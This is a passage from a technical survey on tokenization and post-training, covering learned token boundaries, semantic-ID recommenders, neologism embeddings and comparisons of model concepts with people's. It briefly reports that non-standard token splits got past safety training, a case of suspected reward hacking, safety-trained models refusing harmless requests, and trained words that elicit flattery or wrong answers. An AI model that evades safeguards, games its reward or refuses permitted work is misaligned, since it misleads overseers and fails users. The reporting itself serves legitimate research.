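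The TokSuite models had no preference training, so these results don't show how a tokenizer affects refusals or helpfulness. Altıntaş and colleagues cite some evidence that it can affect them. Geh and others found that splitting the same text into different tokens than the tokenizer would normally produce could get past a model's safety training.

### Reinforcement learning without preferences

In *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026) let a model learn its own token boundaries. The model reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. After a few layers, it decides at each byte whether to end a token there. Larger layers process the resulting shorter sequence, and a final set of layers predicts the next byte.

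A boundary is either present or absent, so ordinary training can't adjust it by a small amount. The model instead draws boundaries at random from a policy $\pi_\theta$, which gives the probability of a boundary at each byte. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ the bytes to predict and $a$ the chosen boundaries, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid a,x) + \log p_\theta(y\mid a,x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big].$$

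The first term improves the predictions for a given set of boundaries. The second is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, with the log-probability of the correct bytes as its reward. It makes boundaries more likely if good predictions follow them.

This signal is very noisy, because some text is hard to predict wherever the boundaries fall. Dauncey and Wattenhofer therefore subtract the score of a quick prediction made from the early layers, before the boundaries have any effect. They also give less weight to rewards that come long after a boundary and subtract the average result at the same position in other texts. GRPO similarly subtracts an average across several answers to a prompt. A further term keeps the policy near one boundary for every five bytes. Without it, the policy would put a boundary after every byte, which helps prediction but increases the compute needed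 to run the model.

The 147-million-parameter model, trained on ordinary web text, learned to put most boundaries at spaces and line breaks, although nothing in its training identified words. Its prediction loss was 1.297 bits per byte, compared with 1.376 for evenly spaced boundaries and 1.372 and 1.386 for two earlier methods of learning boundaries. Boundaries taken from byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual way of building a text tokenizer, gave 1.299. That comparison used the same byte-based architecture and moved each BPE boundary one byte later to avoid revealing upcoming text, so it doesn't show that the method would beat an ordinary language model with BPE tokens. A simpler policy that ignored earlier boundaries had a lower loss, 1.280.

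How closely the boundaries match words depends partly on how much compression the engineers request. When Dauncey and Wattenhofer trained smaller models with a target of one boundary for every two bytes, the policy mostly cut the text into pairs of bytes. When they set the target at one boundary for every four or six bytes, the policy again cut the text at spaces.

The method has a policy and a reward, as RLHF does, but its actions are token boundaries and its reward measures how well the model predicts existing text. It isn't behavioural alignment, because the training uses no comparisons of answers, written principles or tests of correctness. The loss also doesn't require the boundaries to match those of another system, so their agreement with spaces is a result of the training rather than its target. The same algorithm would be behavioural alignment if it rewarded boundaries that led to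 answers people preferred, because how a use of reinforcement learning is classified depends on what earns the reward.

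## Adding new words to a trained language model

Engineers can add new tokens to a language model without changing its existing ones. A new token has no learned meaning at first, so further training has to give it one. On shopping and video platforms, engineers add tokens that stand for products or videos. In research on controlling chatbots, a new token can stand for a way of answering, such as flattery. Both uses can involve both meanings of alignment, because the training links tokens to meanings and may also favour some outputs over others.

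### Giving each product a code

A recommender system predicts what a person will choose next. A language model can do this by reading the person's past choices in order and writing the next one, but it needs a way to name items. Titles are long, and a model can write a plausible title for a product that doesn't exist. Giving each item its own token would require millions of new tokens, and nothing learned about one phone stand would carry over to another. A semantic ID is a compromise that names each item with a short sequence of tokens, some of which are shared with similar items.

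Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniOneRec*, describe an open-source recommender of this kind. A frozen text encoder turns an item's title and description into a vector $x$. Residual quantization then rounds the vector in several steps, each with its own codebook. The first step picks the nearest entry, as an image tokenizer does for a patch. The next step subtracts that entry and rounds the remainder, called the residual. Starting from $r_0 = x$, level $l$ computes

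$$c_l = \arg\min_k \lVert r_l - e_k^{(l)}\rVert, \qquad r_{l+1} = r_l - e_{c_l}^{(l)},$$

where $e_k^{(l)}$ is entry $k$ of that level's codebook. The numbers $c_0, c_1, \dots$ are the item's code.

Suppose a phone stand has the vector $(2.3, 0.8)$ and there are two codebooks with three entries each:

| Step | Vector to round | Squared distance to each entry | Choice | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
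| 1 | $(2.3, 0.8)$ | $a_1=(2,1)$: 0.13; $a_2=(0,2)$: 6.73; $a_3=(-2,0)$: 19.13 | $a_1$ | $(0.3, -0.2)$ |
| 2 | $(0.3, -0.2)$ | $b_1=(0.3,0.3)$: 0.25; $b_2=(0.2,-0.2)$: 0.01; $b_3=(-0.3,0)$: 0.40 | $b_2$ | $(0.1, 0)$ |

The phone stand's code is $a_1b_2$. The two entries add up to $(2.2, 0.8)$, which reduces the squared error from 0.13 after the first step to 0.01. A phone case at $(1.8, 1.0)$ would get the code $a_1b_3$. Both codes start with $a_1$, so what the model learns about that token applies to both products.

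MiniOneRec uses three levels of 256 entries, which adds only 768 new tokens and allows about 16.8 million codes. Kong and colleagues say this is enough for catalogues of hundreds of millions of products, but many products would have to share a code. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses 8,192 entries per level, which allows about 550 billion codes.

If two items share a complete code, no later training can teach the model to recommend one rather than the other, for the same reason that it can't tell apart two images with identical tokens. But Gusak and Frolov (2026) point out in *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* that sharing can also let a rarely bought item benefit from data about a similar one.

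### Teaching the model what the codes mean

*Fine-grained Semantics Integration for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2026) divides the usual training into tokenization, alignment and preference learning. Alignment here means teaching the model how the codes relate to language, whereas a chatbot developer would use the word for preference learning.

Some papers use "alignment" in both senses. Kong and colleagues align codes with text, and also say they apply GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, "for alignment". The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's OneRec team, uses "alignment" for linking codes to text, for a later combination of distillation and reinforcement learning, and for a test of whether the model follows instructions.

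OpenOneRec begins code alignment by giving each new token a random embedding, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the existing embeddings. The new embeddings statistically resemble word embeddings but aren't tied to any product. Training first adjusts only the new embeddings and, in the larger model, the matching parts of the output layer. It then adjusts the whole model, using item captions, people's viewing and shopping histories, descriptions of users with codes mixed into the text, and general text.

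*Awakening Dormant Users* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another Kuaishou system, in which the model learns to produce a product's code from its title, price and category, and to produce the title or category from the code.

*OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, after this kind of training, a model can describe roughly what product a code represents but gets some details wrong. Asked to explain one four-token code, the model correctly named a "Manuka Honey and Manuka Oil Skin Cream" but filed it under cleansers instead of moisturisers. For another code, it described a 25-colour camouflage make-up palette when the real one had 15 colours. Liu and colleagues call this ability emergent, although writing descriptions of codes is one of the four tasks in their alignment stage.

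A model can learn whole codes without understanding the tokens that make them up. The first token of a code usually stands for a broad group of products, but *Fine-grained Semantics Integration* reports that a conventionally aligned model, when asked what such a token meant, named one specific product. The paper's system, TS-Rec, uses another language model to describe what the items sharing a token have in common and to list keywords. It averages the keywords' embeddings to get the token's starting embedding, then trains the recommender to translate between the token and its description.

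On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, a model trained with TS-Rec produced exactly the right code from a title, and the right title from a code, more than twice as often as a model that started with random embeddings and learned only whole codes. Recommendations improved much less. The item a person actually chose next was among the model's first five suggestions 11.5% of the time, up from 10.8%, a relative gain of 7%. On office products, accuracy from title to code rose by only 38%, yet recommendations improved by 11%. Nearly all of that 11% came from the starting embeddings, and training on token descriptions added little. A model's accuracy at translating codes is therefore a poor guide to how much its recommendations will improve.

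A model can get some use out of codes even before it has learned what they mean. Kong and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen model people's histories of office products and asked it to predict the next item. When the histories used titles, the right product was among the model's first five suggestions 0.4% of the time. When they used codes, the figure was 4.6%, perhaps because people often choose products whose codes resemble earlier ones. The fully trained system did much better, at 14.2%.

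### Rewarding the right recommendation

OneRec-Think goes on to train the model's recommendations with a reward. The model first learns from examples to write some reasoning about a person's interests before naming an item. GRPO then rewards reasoning that leads to the item the person actually chose. If $s$ is that item's code, with $L$ tokens, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of codes the model ranks highest after its reasoning, the reward is

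$$R = \max_{\hat{s}\in\mathcal{B}} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}[\hat{s}^{\,l} = s^{\,l}],$$

the largest number of positions in which any candidate matches. If the person chose $a_1b_2c_5$ and the candidates were $a_1b_2c_7$ and $a_3b_1c_5$, the reward would be 2. Rewarding only exact matches would usually give every attempt zero, which would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from.

Liu and colleagues used data on Amazon beauty products to measure the effect of each addition, starting from a model trained only on sequences of codes. NDCG@5, the second measure in the table, is higher when the right item is nearer the top of the list.

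| | Code alignment | Reasoning and reward training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The new embeddings, then the whole model | The policy |
| What it has to match | Text about items and users, and their histories | Example reasoning, then the person's next choice |
| What stays fixed | The code assigned to each item | The code assigned to each item |
| Right item in first five | 4.60% to 5.32% | 5.32% to 5.63% |
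| NDCG@5 | 0.0314 to 0.0342 | 0.0342 to 0.0398 |

Code alignment mainly put more of the right items in the top five, and the later training mainly moved them up the list. But the right-hand column shows the combined effect of learning from examples and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

TS-Rec offers a cleaner test. On industrial products, reward training raised the success rate of its first five recommendations from 11.5% to 13.0%. With the same reward training, MiniOneRec's usual starting model reached only 11.6%. The gain from better code alignment was therefore about 0.7 percentage points before reward training and about 1.4 points afterwards, although the weaker starting models in the two comparisons may not have been identical. The result fits the researchers' view that reinforcement learning works better when the model has already learned what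 the codes mean. Kong and colleagues had reported 13.2% for MiniOneRec on the same products, so comparisons within one set of runs are safer than those between papers.

A large gain from reward training can also be partly a recovery. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2027), reward training raised the success rate for video games from 2.6% to 8.5%. Before reward training, the model had learned to reason from examples and scored below SASRec, a conventional recommender that reached 5.0%.

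The choice of reward matters too, because aligning the codes with language doesn't prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. When Kong and colleagues replaced part of their reward with scores from a frozen conventional recommender, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which they suspect was reward hacking.

The OneRec team's later *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that OneRec-Think and OpenOneRec did not recommend significantly better when they reasoned first. It argues that for reasoning to help, a model needs both item tokens grounded in language and well-structured examples of reasoning. The new system, OneReason, includes more varied training on codes and text. Even then, reasoning didn't help when the engineers applied reward training to several kinds of recommendation at once, but it did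 when they trained each kind separately and combined the results afterwards.

Semantic IDs may not be worth the trouble on these benchmarks. Gusak and Frolov retrained SASRec, which uses neither a language model nor semantic IDs, with a better loss that compares the right item with the entire catalogue. On beauty products, it beat the published results of all six semantic-ID systems they checked. Their audit didn't include OneRec-Think, but Liu and colleagues followed the data preparation of one of the six. In that set-up, the retrained SASRec included the right item in its first ten suggestions 8.8% of the time, against 7.9% for OneRec-Think. The gains in the table above show that code alignment and reward training improved one system, but they don't show that it was the best available.

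Results in real use are more favourable. Liu and colleagues tested OneRec-Think on 1.29% of Kuaishou's traffic for a week, and time spent in the app rose by 0.159%, an increase they consider substantial for a platform of Kuaishou's size.

Reward training for recommendations is behavioural alignment as defined here, because it makes outputs fit what people chose. The evidence of preference is weaker than in chatbot training, where a labeller compares two answers. Clicks, purchases and more time in the app don't show which other items the person would have preferred, or whether they were glad of their choice.

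### Two alignment taxes

In work on chatbots, an "alignment tax" is ability that a model loses when developers train it to behave better. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, use the term for forgetting or hallucination, and suggest avoiding the tax by updating only some of the parameters or concentrating on key tokens. Preference training can also cause such a loss. For example, the safety-trained models described earlier refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers after DPO.

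Gusak and Frolov use "LLM alignment tax" for the work of teaching a language model what item tokens mean. Engineers have to choose starting embeddings, design training tasks, and decide which parts of the model to freeze and for how long. They trace some of the difficulty to the codes themselves, because most item tokenizers are trained to preserve information about each item but not to make the later tokens of a code easy to predict from the earlier ones. One way to reduce this work is to build identifiers out of ordinary words, which the model has already learned.

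This second tax is mostly extra work and computation, but it can also cause the first. After OpenOneRec taught its model about items and recommendations, the model was worse at following instructions and reasoning. OpenOneRec repaired some of the damage by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of general and recommendation tasks, then used the original Qwen3 model as a teacher. The new model wrote answers to general questions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing tokens to which the teacher also assigned high probability.

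The added vocabulary complicated this repair because the original model has no item tokens and can't give them a probability. Discarding every answer that contained one would have biased the training, and the engineers warn that the model might then have produced more and more item tokens until training collapsed. Instead, they used only general questions, which call for ordinary text, and penalised and truncated any answer containing an item token. Preference training faces the same vocabulary mismatch when the policy and the reference model have different tokenizers.

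OpenOneRec's standard version was trained on 32 billion tokens before fine-tuning. That total covers more than code alignment, because the same training also taught the model to recommend and included general text to limit forgetting. Gusak and Frolov complain that papers rarely report the amount of training used for alignment separately. They want researchers to report how they initialized the new embeddings, what they froze, and how much of the final improvement came from alignment.

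### A new word for a behaviour

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) avoids the risk of forgetting by freezing the whole model and training only the embedding of an added word, or neologism. For example, if the new word is "~short" and a user adds "Give me a ~short answer" to a question, the model should answer briefly. The model can't infer the word's meaning from its spelling, because the new token has its own embedding, which starts as a copy of an unrelated word's. The new word can appear in the model's input but not in its output. If a prompt doesn't contain the word, the model gives exactly the same probabilities as before.

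For each of seven behaviours, Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions and had a strong language model write three answers to each that showed the behaviour. They paired these with ordinary answers from Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, and trained the new embedding on Gemma with a preference loss called APO-up, a variant of DPO. If $\rho(y)$ is again an answer's log-ratio, $y_w$ the answer showing the behaviour and $y_l$ the ordinary one, the loss, written with DPO's signs, is

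$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w)\big).$$

The first term is the DPO loss. The second rewards the model for making the preferred answer more probable than it was at the start, which addresses the weakness of DPO described earlier. With $\beta$ at 0.1, log-ratios of $+2$ and $-1$ give a total loss of about 1.15, and log-ratios of $-1$ and $-4$ give about 1.30. DPO alone would give both cases the same loss.

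Hewitt and colleagues use a post-training objective to give a symbol its meaning. The gradient passes through the frozen network and changes a single vector. The method has the mathematical form of preference training, but nobody judged which answers were better. The researchers chose a behaviour and labelled the answers that showed it as preferred, even when the behaviour was giving wrong answers. A preference loss can therefore make a model better or worse for its users, depending on the labels.

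Each score in the table is the percentage of the gap between Gemma's default behaviour and the training examples that the word closed. A score of 100% means the word worked as well as the examples, and a higher score means it overshot them. Another language model rated flattery, refusal and wrongness from 1 to 10.

| Behaviour | Default, then training examples | Preference loss | Plain likelihood loss | Explanation instead of word | Best synonym |
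|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778, then 1,512 words | 36% | 4% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 787, then 90 words | 105% | 103% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 42.9, then 1.2 sentences | 98% | 99% | 98% | 86% |
| Using "like" | 0.3%, then 9.0% of words | 103% | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6, then 8.5 | 103% | 65% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 1.3, then 9.1 | 95% | 79% | 76% | 44% |
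| Wrong answers | 1.3, then 7.6 | 103% | 110% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | 92% | 70% | 83% | 39% |

The plain likelihood loss makes the training answers more probable without comparing them with ordinary answers. It worked about as well as the preference loss for short answers, single sentences and wrong answers. The preference loss helped most with long answers, flattery and the word "like".

Gemma learned less from examples in the prompt than from trained embeddings. For the last five behaviours in the table, ten examples closed 46% of the gap on average, compared with 101% for the trained words. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86% from examples alone, so the method is less necessary for a stronger model.

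New words also worked for subtler behaviours. Hewitt and colleagues trained words for five topics, such as islands or payments, to make the model mention the topic in answers to unrelated questions. On a scale from 0 to 2 that also counts fluency and relevance, the words scored between 1.54 and 1.91, and written descriptions of the topics scored between 1.72 and 1.92. In a separate experiment, they trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a quality that is hard to describe in an instruction. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. When the goal was a short answer, the examples worked better, with 92% success against 74% for the word.

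A new word trained in a single phrase works less well in other phrases. The average score fell from 101% with the original phrase to 75% across a wider set of phrasings, and to 52% when a prompt combined two new words. Training with more varied phrases and a penalty on unusually large embeddings raised the score across phrasings to 105%, but barely helped with pairs of new words, which scored 54%. Training with varied phrases but no penalty raised the score for pairs to 76%.

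### Checking the model's explanation of a word

The training data contained no descriptions of the new words, but Gemma could often generate text about what they meant. Its explanation of the word for wrong answers was that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". A model can make up a plausible explanation, so Hewitt and colleagues tested the explanations using what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with its explanation and measured whether the same behaviour followed.

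For longer explanations, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and nearly the same questions without the word for comparison. A Gemini model turned the responses into one instruction for each word. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, almost as much as the words themselves. But Gemini may have contributed to this result, because it had access to Gemma's answers as well as Gemma's descriptions of them. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word that makes Gemma use "like", where Gemini may have based the instruction on the repeated "like" in the responses.

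Single synonyms did much worse, averaging 39% even when the researchers picked the best one for each behaviour. Many of the synonyms seem to come from the existing word whose embedding was the starting point for the new word. The new word for using "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. The new word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". Training had added a behaviour to these embeddings without removing all of their old meaning.

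An explanation can also be false and still change a model's behaviour. Gemma's explanation of the word for single-sentence answers falsely described it as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" among ten synonyms. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Asking for "a record answer" left Gemma's average at 42.8, so not every odd word had this effect. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect from their meaning. Plug-in evaluation can therefore confirm that an explanation changes a model's behaviour, but not that a person reading it would understand why.

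## Comparing a model's concepts with people's before and after post-training

Post-training changes a model's answers, and it could also change how the model organises concepts, for example by moving "lion" closer to "bear" and further from "guitar". In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared the concepts of 77 open-weight models with those of people. Instruction tuning (training on example requests and responses) was the strongest predictor of human-like concepts among the features they examined. If that is right, training for better behaviour also increases representational alignment. But they inferred each model's concepts from its answers to questions, and instruction tuning also makes models better at answering questions.

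### From answers to a map

Studdiford and colleagues chose 128 concepts, including "lion", "banjo" and "taxi", from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. In an earlier project, 12,340 participants had made 4.7 million judgments about the objects in the database. For each judgment, they looked at three objects and picked the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) explains why this task can work better than asking people to rate similarity on a numerical scale. People may use a scale differently from one another, and they may not be able to judge exactly how similar two things seem. Some triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, have no obvious answer. Because people disagree about these, even an ideal model could predict only about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% by guessing.

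A method called SPoSE, which *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) applied to such judgments, turns them into a map. It gives each object $i$ a vector $x_i$ of numbers that are zero or greater, and assumes that people tend to choose the pair with the largest dot product. For objects $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{x_i^\top x_j}}{e^{x_i^\top x_j}+e^{x_i^\top x_k}+e^{x_j^\top x_k}}.$$

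Suppose the first number in each vector reflects how animal-like an object is and the second how musical it is. With lion at $(2,0)$, bear at $(1.5,0)$ and guitar at $(0,2)$, the dot product is 3 for lion and bear and 0 for the other pairs. The formula then predicts that 91% of people will pair the lion with the bear. Fitting the map, like fitting a reward model, means adjusting numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A penalty keeps most of the numbers in the vectors at zero, which makes it easier to see what each dimension stands for.

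The models answered a slightly different question. A prompt named one concept, asked which of two others was more similar to it, and told the model to reply with the name alone. Each model answered 35,000 such questions, drawn at random from about a million possible ones. An algorithm then placed the 128 concepts in a space of 30 dimensions so that the distances fitted the answers. If $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between concepts $i$ and $j$, the assumption is

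$$\Pr(j \text{ chosen over } k \text{ as more similar to } i) = f(D_{ik}-D_{ij}),$$

where $f$ rises with the difference and equals one half at zero. An answer of "bear" for lion therefore pulls lion and bear together relative to lion and guitar. No single answer gives a distance, but thousands of overlapping ones leave little freedom in where the points can go. Studdiford and colleagues calculated that about 31,000 would be enough.

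The approach works well for people. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a map of 30 words built from people's answers predicted 75% of the answers not used to build it, which matched how often people agreed with one another. Using different algorithms for people and models probably matters little, because Studdiford and colleagues got almost identical maps when they applied both algorithms to human judgments of 77 concepts.

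### Scoring the match between two maps

The axes of such a map are arbitrary, so two maps can contain the same information even if one is a rotated or enlarged version of the other. Procrustes analysis removes these differences before comparing them. It finds the rotation $Q$, scale $s$ and shift $t$ that bring the model's points $m_i$ as close as possible to the human points $h_i$. The score is

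$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - (sQm_i+t)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average human point. A score of 1 means a perfect match after the adjustment.

Here is an invented example with three concepts in two dimensions:

| Concept | Human map | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| lion | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| bear | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(3,0)$ |
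| guitar | $(0,3)$ | $(-3,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |

Model A's map is the human map rotated by 90 degrees. Its points for bear and guitar are therefore in different places from the human ones, but rotating the map back makes every point coincide, so $R^2$ is 1. Model B's map differs in substance, because it places the lion closer to the guitar than to the bear. Its best fit still has an $R^2$ of 0.52, since rotation and scaling can hide much of the difference when there are only three points.

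Comparing more concepts reduces this upward bias but doesn't remove it. Two unrelated, evenly spread clouds of 128 points in 30 dimensions would score about 0.16. Real concepts are less evenly spread, which lowers the score, but not to zero. A score near 0.1 in this study may therefore reflect little more than chance.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the pairwise comparison from the first section, avoids fitting one map to the other. It correlates the two systems' lists of similarities or distances:

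$$r = \operatorname{corr}\big(\{S^{A}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{S^{B}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

In the human map, the distances for lion–bear, lion–guitar and bear–guitar are 1, 3 and 3.16. Model A has the same distances, so it scores 1. Model B's distances are 3, 1 and 3.16, so it scores $-0.38$.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares patterns of similarity. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two systems' vectors for the same concepts, after subtracting each system's average vector. In its simplest, linear form,

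$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating or uniformly enlarging either system leaves the result unchanged, so Model A again scores 1. Model B scores 0.45. Unlike Procrustes analysis as used here, RSA and CKA can compare systems whose vectors have different lengths.

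The three measures give different results for Model B, but they ranked the real models almost identically. Procrustes scores had a correlation of 0.99 with CKA and 0.97 with RSA, so the findings don't depend on which measure is used. Their agreement doesn't show whether the maps are accurate, because all three measures start from maps built from the same answers.

### What went with human-like maps

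Instruction-tuned models scored 0.13 higher than others in a regression that controlled for model family, size, architecture and amount of training data. That is a large difference, given that the best model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, scored 0.49. Wider internal layers and longer context windows also predicted higher scores, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.05. When Studdiford and colleagues repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love", the coefficient for instruction tuning rose to 0.235.

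Many of the tuned models had also had preference training or reinforcement learning, so the 0.13 doesn't belong to any one method. A few families publish a checkpoint after each stage, which allows a closer look:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
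| Tülu 3 8B | | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

The last row differs from the paper's comparison of training stages, which gives the Llama 3.1 base model a score of 0.358, and 0.424 after RLVR. In the paper's full ranking, 0.358 is the score of the finished Tülu 3 model and 0.424 is the score of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, which wasn't made by continuing Tülu's training. The ranking's labels make more sense, and with them the score no longer appears to fall after SFT.

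Supervised fine-tuning and DPO then raised the score in every case where it was measured both before and after the stage, though DPO added only 0.01 to each OLMo model. Studdiford and colleagues describe RLVR's effect as more muted. RLVR made almost no difference to two models and lowered the score of OLMo 2 7B by 0.116, so it is too early to say what its typical effect is. Four models from three families are also too few for firm conclusions about the other stages.

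Vocabulary size was barely correlated with the score ($r=0.10$). A base model and its tuned version normally share a tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the gap between them. The way a tokenizer splits words could still affect the score, since vocabulary size is a poor measure of it.

Two comparisons are surprising if the score measures how well a system understands concepts. GPT-5.4, a much more capable commercial model, scored below some open models that do worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, scored high despite being far smaller than any of the language models. But Studdiford and colleagues used FastText's vectors directly and inferred the language models' concepts from their answers to questions, so only the language models could lose points by misunderstanding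 a prompt.

### Better concepts or better answers

Studdiford and colleagues tested the models by asking them questions instead of reading their activations, the vectors in their layers, for two reasons. First, nobody has a general way to tell which part of a model holds its knowledge of concepts, so a comparison across dozens of designs could compare different things. Second, if people and models take the same kind of test, a difference in results is less likely to come from a difference in method. Psychologists have always had to study people this way, treating them as black boxes, as Muttenthaler and colleagues put it.

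The concern about activations is well founded, because someone who picked the same layer for every model could easily miss the best one. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared activations of this kind, the hidden states of eight models, with maps built from the models' own answers. When a prompt asked about a single word, the best match was about 30% of the way through the layers. When they averaged a word's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match was about 72% of the way through.

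The claim of fairness is weaker because people in the THINGS project judged pictures, while the models read words. In the database, "bow", one of the 128 concepts, means a knot with two loops. A person would see the knot, but a model might take the word to mean a weapon. Studdiford and colleagues found that words with several meanings matched the human map less well, as this difference would predict.

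Base and tuned models also received slightly different prompts. Tuned models received the question in the chat format they had trained on, where appropriate, while base models received it as plain text ending in "Answer:". Without that cue, a base model, which has learned to continue documents, could reasonably follow the question with more quiz questions instead of an answer.

Suppose a base model and its tuned version have identical concepts, and both place the lion nearer to the bear than to the guitar. Across 100 questions of this kind, the tuned version picks the more similar item 95 times. The base model answers properly in only 40 cases and otherwise names an option at random, so it picks the more similar item about 70 times. If $f$ is the logistic function from the reward model, these rates imply differences in squared distance of about 2.9 and 0.8, so the base model's concepts would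 look much less distinct. Procrustes scaling can correct for a map that is too small overall, but the random answers also scatter the points, which no rotation or scaling can undo.

Several of the individual scores look more like this kind of failure than like a lack of concepts:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
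| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.143, which may be close to chance. This is far below the score of the base version of its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B, and about the same as that of a Gemma 3 model a seventh of its size. A likely explanation is that its outputs often didn't answer the question. The model had already been trained on so much text that it is hard to believe it learned mainly from the comparatively short instruction tuning that lions resemble bears more than guitars.

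*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) provides independent evidence of this problem. The study asked models to list properties that come to mind for abstract words such as "justice". It classified the properties, for example as emotions or word associations, and correlated the results with people's. When base models got the original prompt with one example, less than half of their outputs were usable lists of four properties. The base versions of Gemma 3 12B and 27B were unreliable even with three examples.

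For two models that could do the task, Chlapanis and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions the same prompt, written as text to continue, with three examples. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had a correlation of 0.411 with people, and the tuned version had 0.369. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.453 and 0.359. In the table above, however, the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B does much better than the base version, so which version does better can change with the task and prompt.

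This doesn't show that instruction tuning makes concepts less human-like. The two extra examples could influence the answers. When Chlapanis and colleagues chose examples that emphasised one type of property, base models shifted towards that type about twice as much as tuned models did. The prompt format also affected tuned models' results. The correlation for the tuned Qwen3 8B ranged from 0.286 to 0.373 depending on the format and number of examples, a spread nearly as wide as the gap between the model's base and tuned versions.

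How human-like a model looks also depends on what the researcher asks it to do. When asked to list properties, none of 21 models had a correlation with people above about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate words directly on qualities such as emotion, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. Such a large difference between tasks suggests that the score doesn't measure only the model's concepts.

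Linguists have run into the same problem. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared asking a model about language with reading the probabilities it assigns to words and sentences. For instance, a researcher can check whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version, instead of asking it whether the sentence is grammatical. Reading the probabilities generally worked as well or better, so a wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) similarly argues that the extra demands of a test can hide what small models are able to do.

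The pattern of benchmark scores fits this explanation, though it doesn't prove it. Across the open models, agreement with people correlated at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard. Studdiford and colleagues take the IFEval result to show that their agreement score reflects both a model's knowledge and its ability to use that knowledge as instructed. That reading is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say that tuning brought the models' "representations closer into alignment with humans", because a model could improve its score just by getting better at using what it already knows as instructed.

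Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and suggest training models that differ in one factor at a time. Such experiments would show whether instruction tuning causes the higher score, but to learn why, the researchers would also need to change how they measure concepts.

### How much answers reveal about activations

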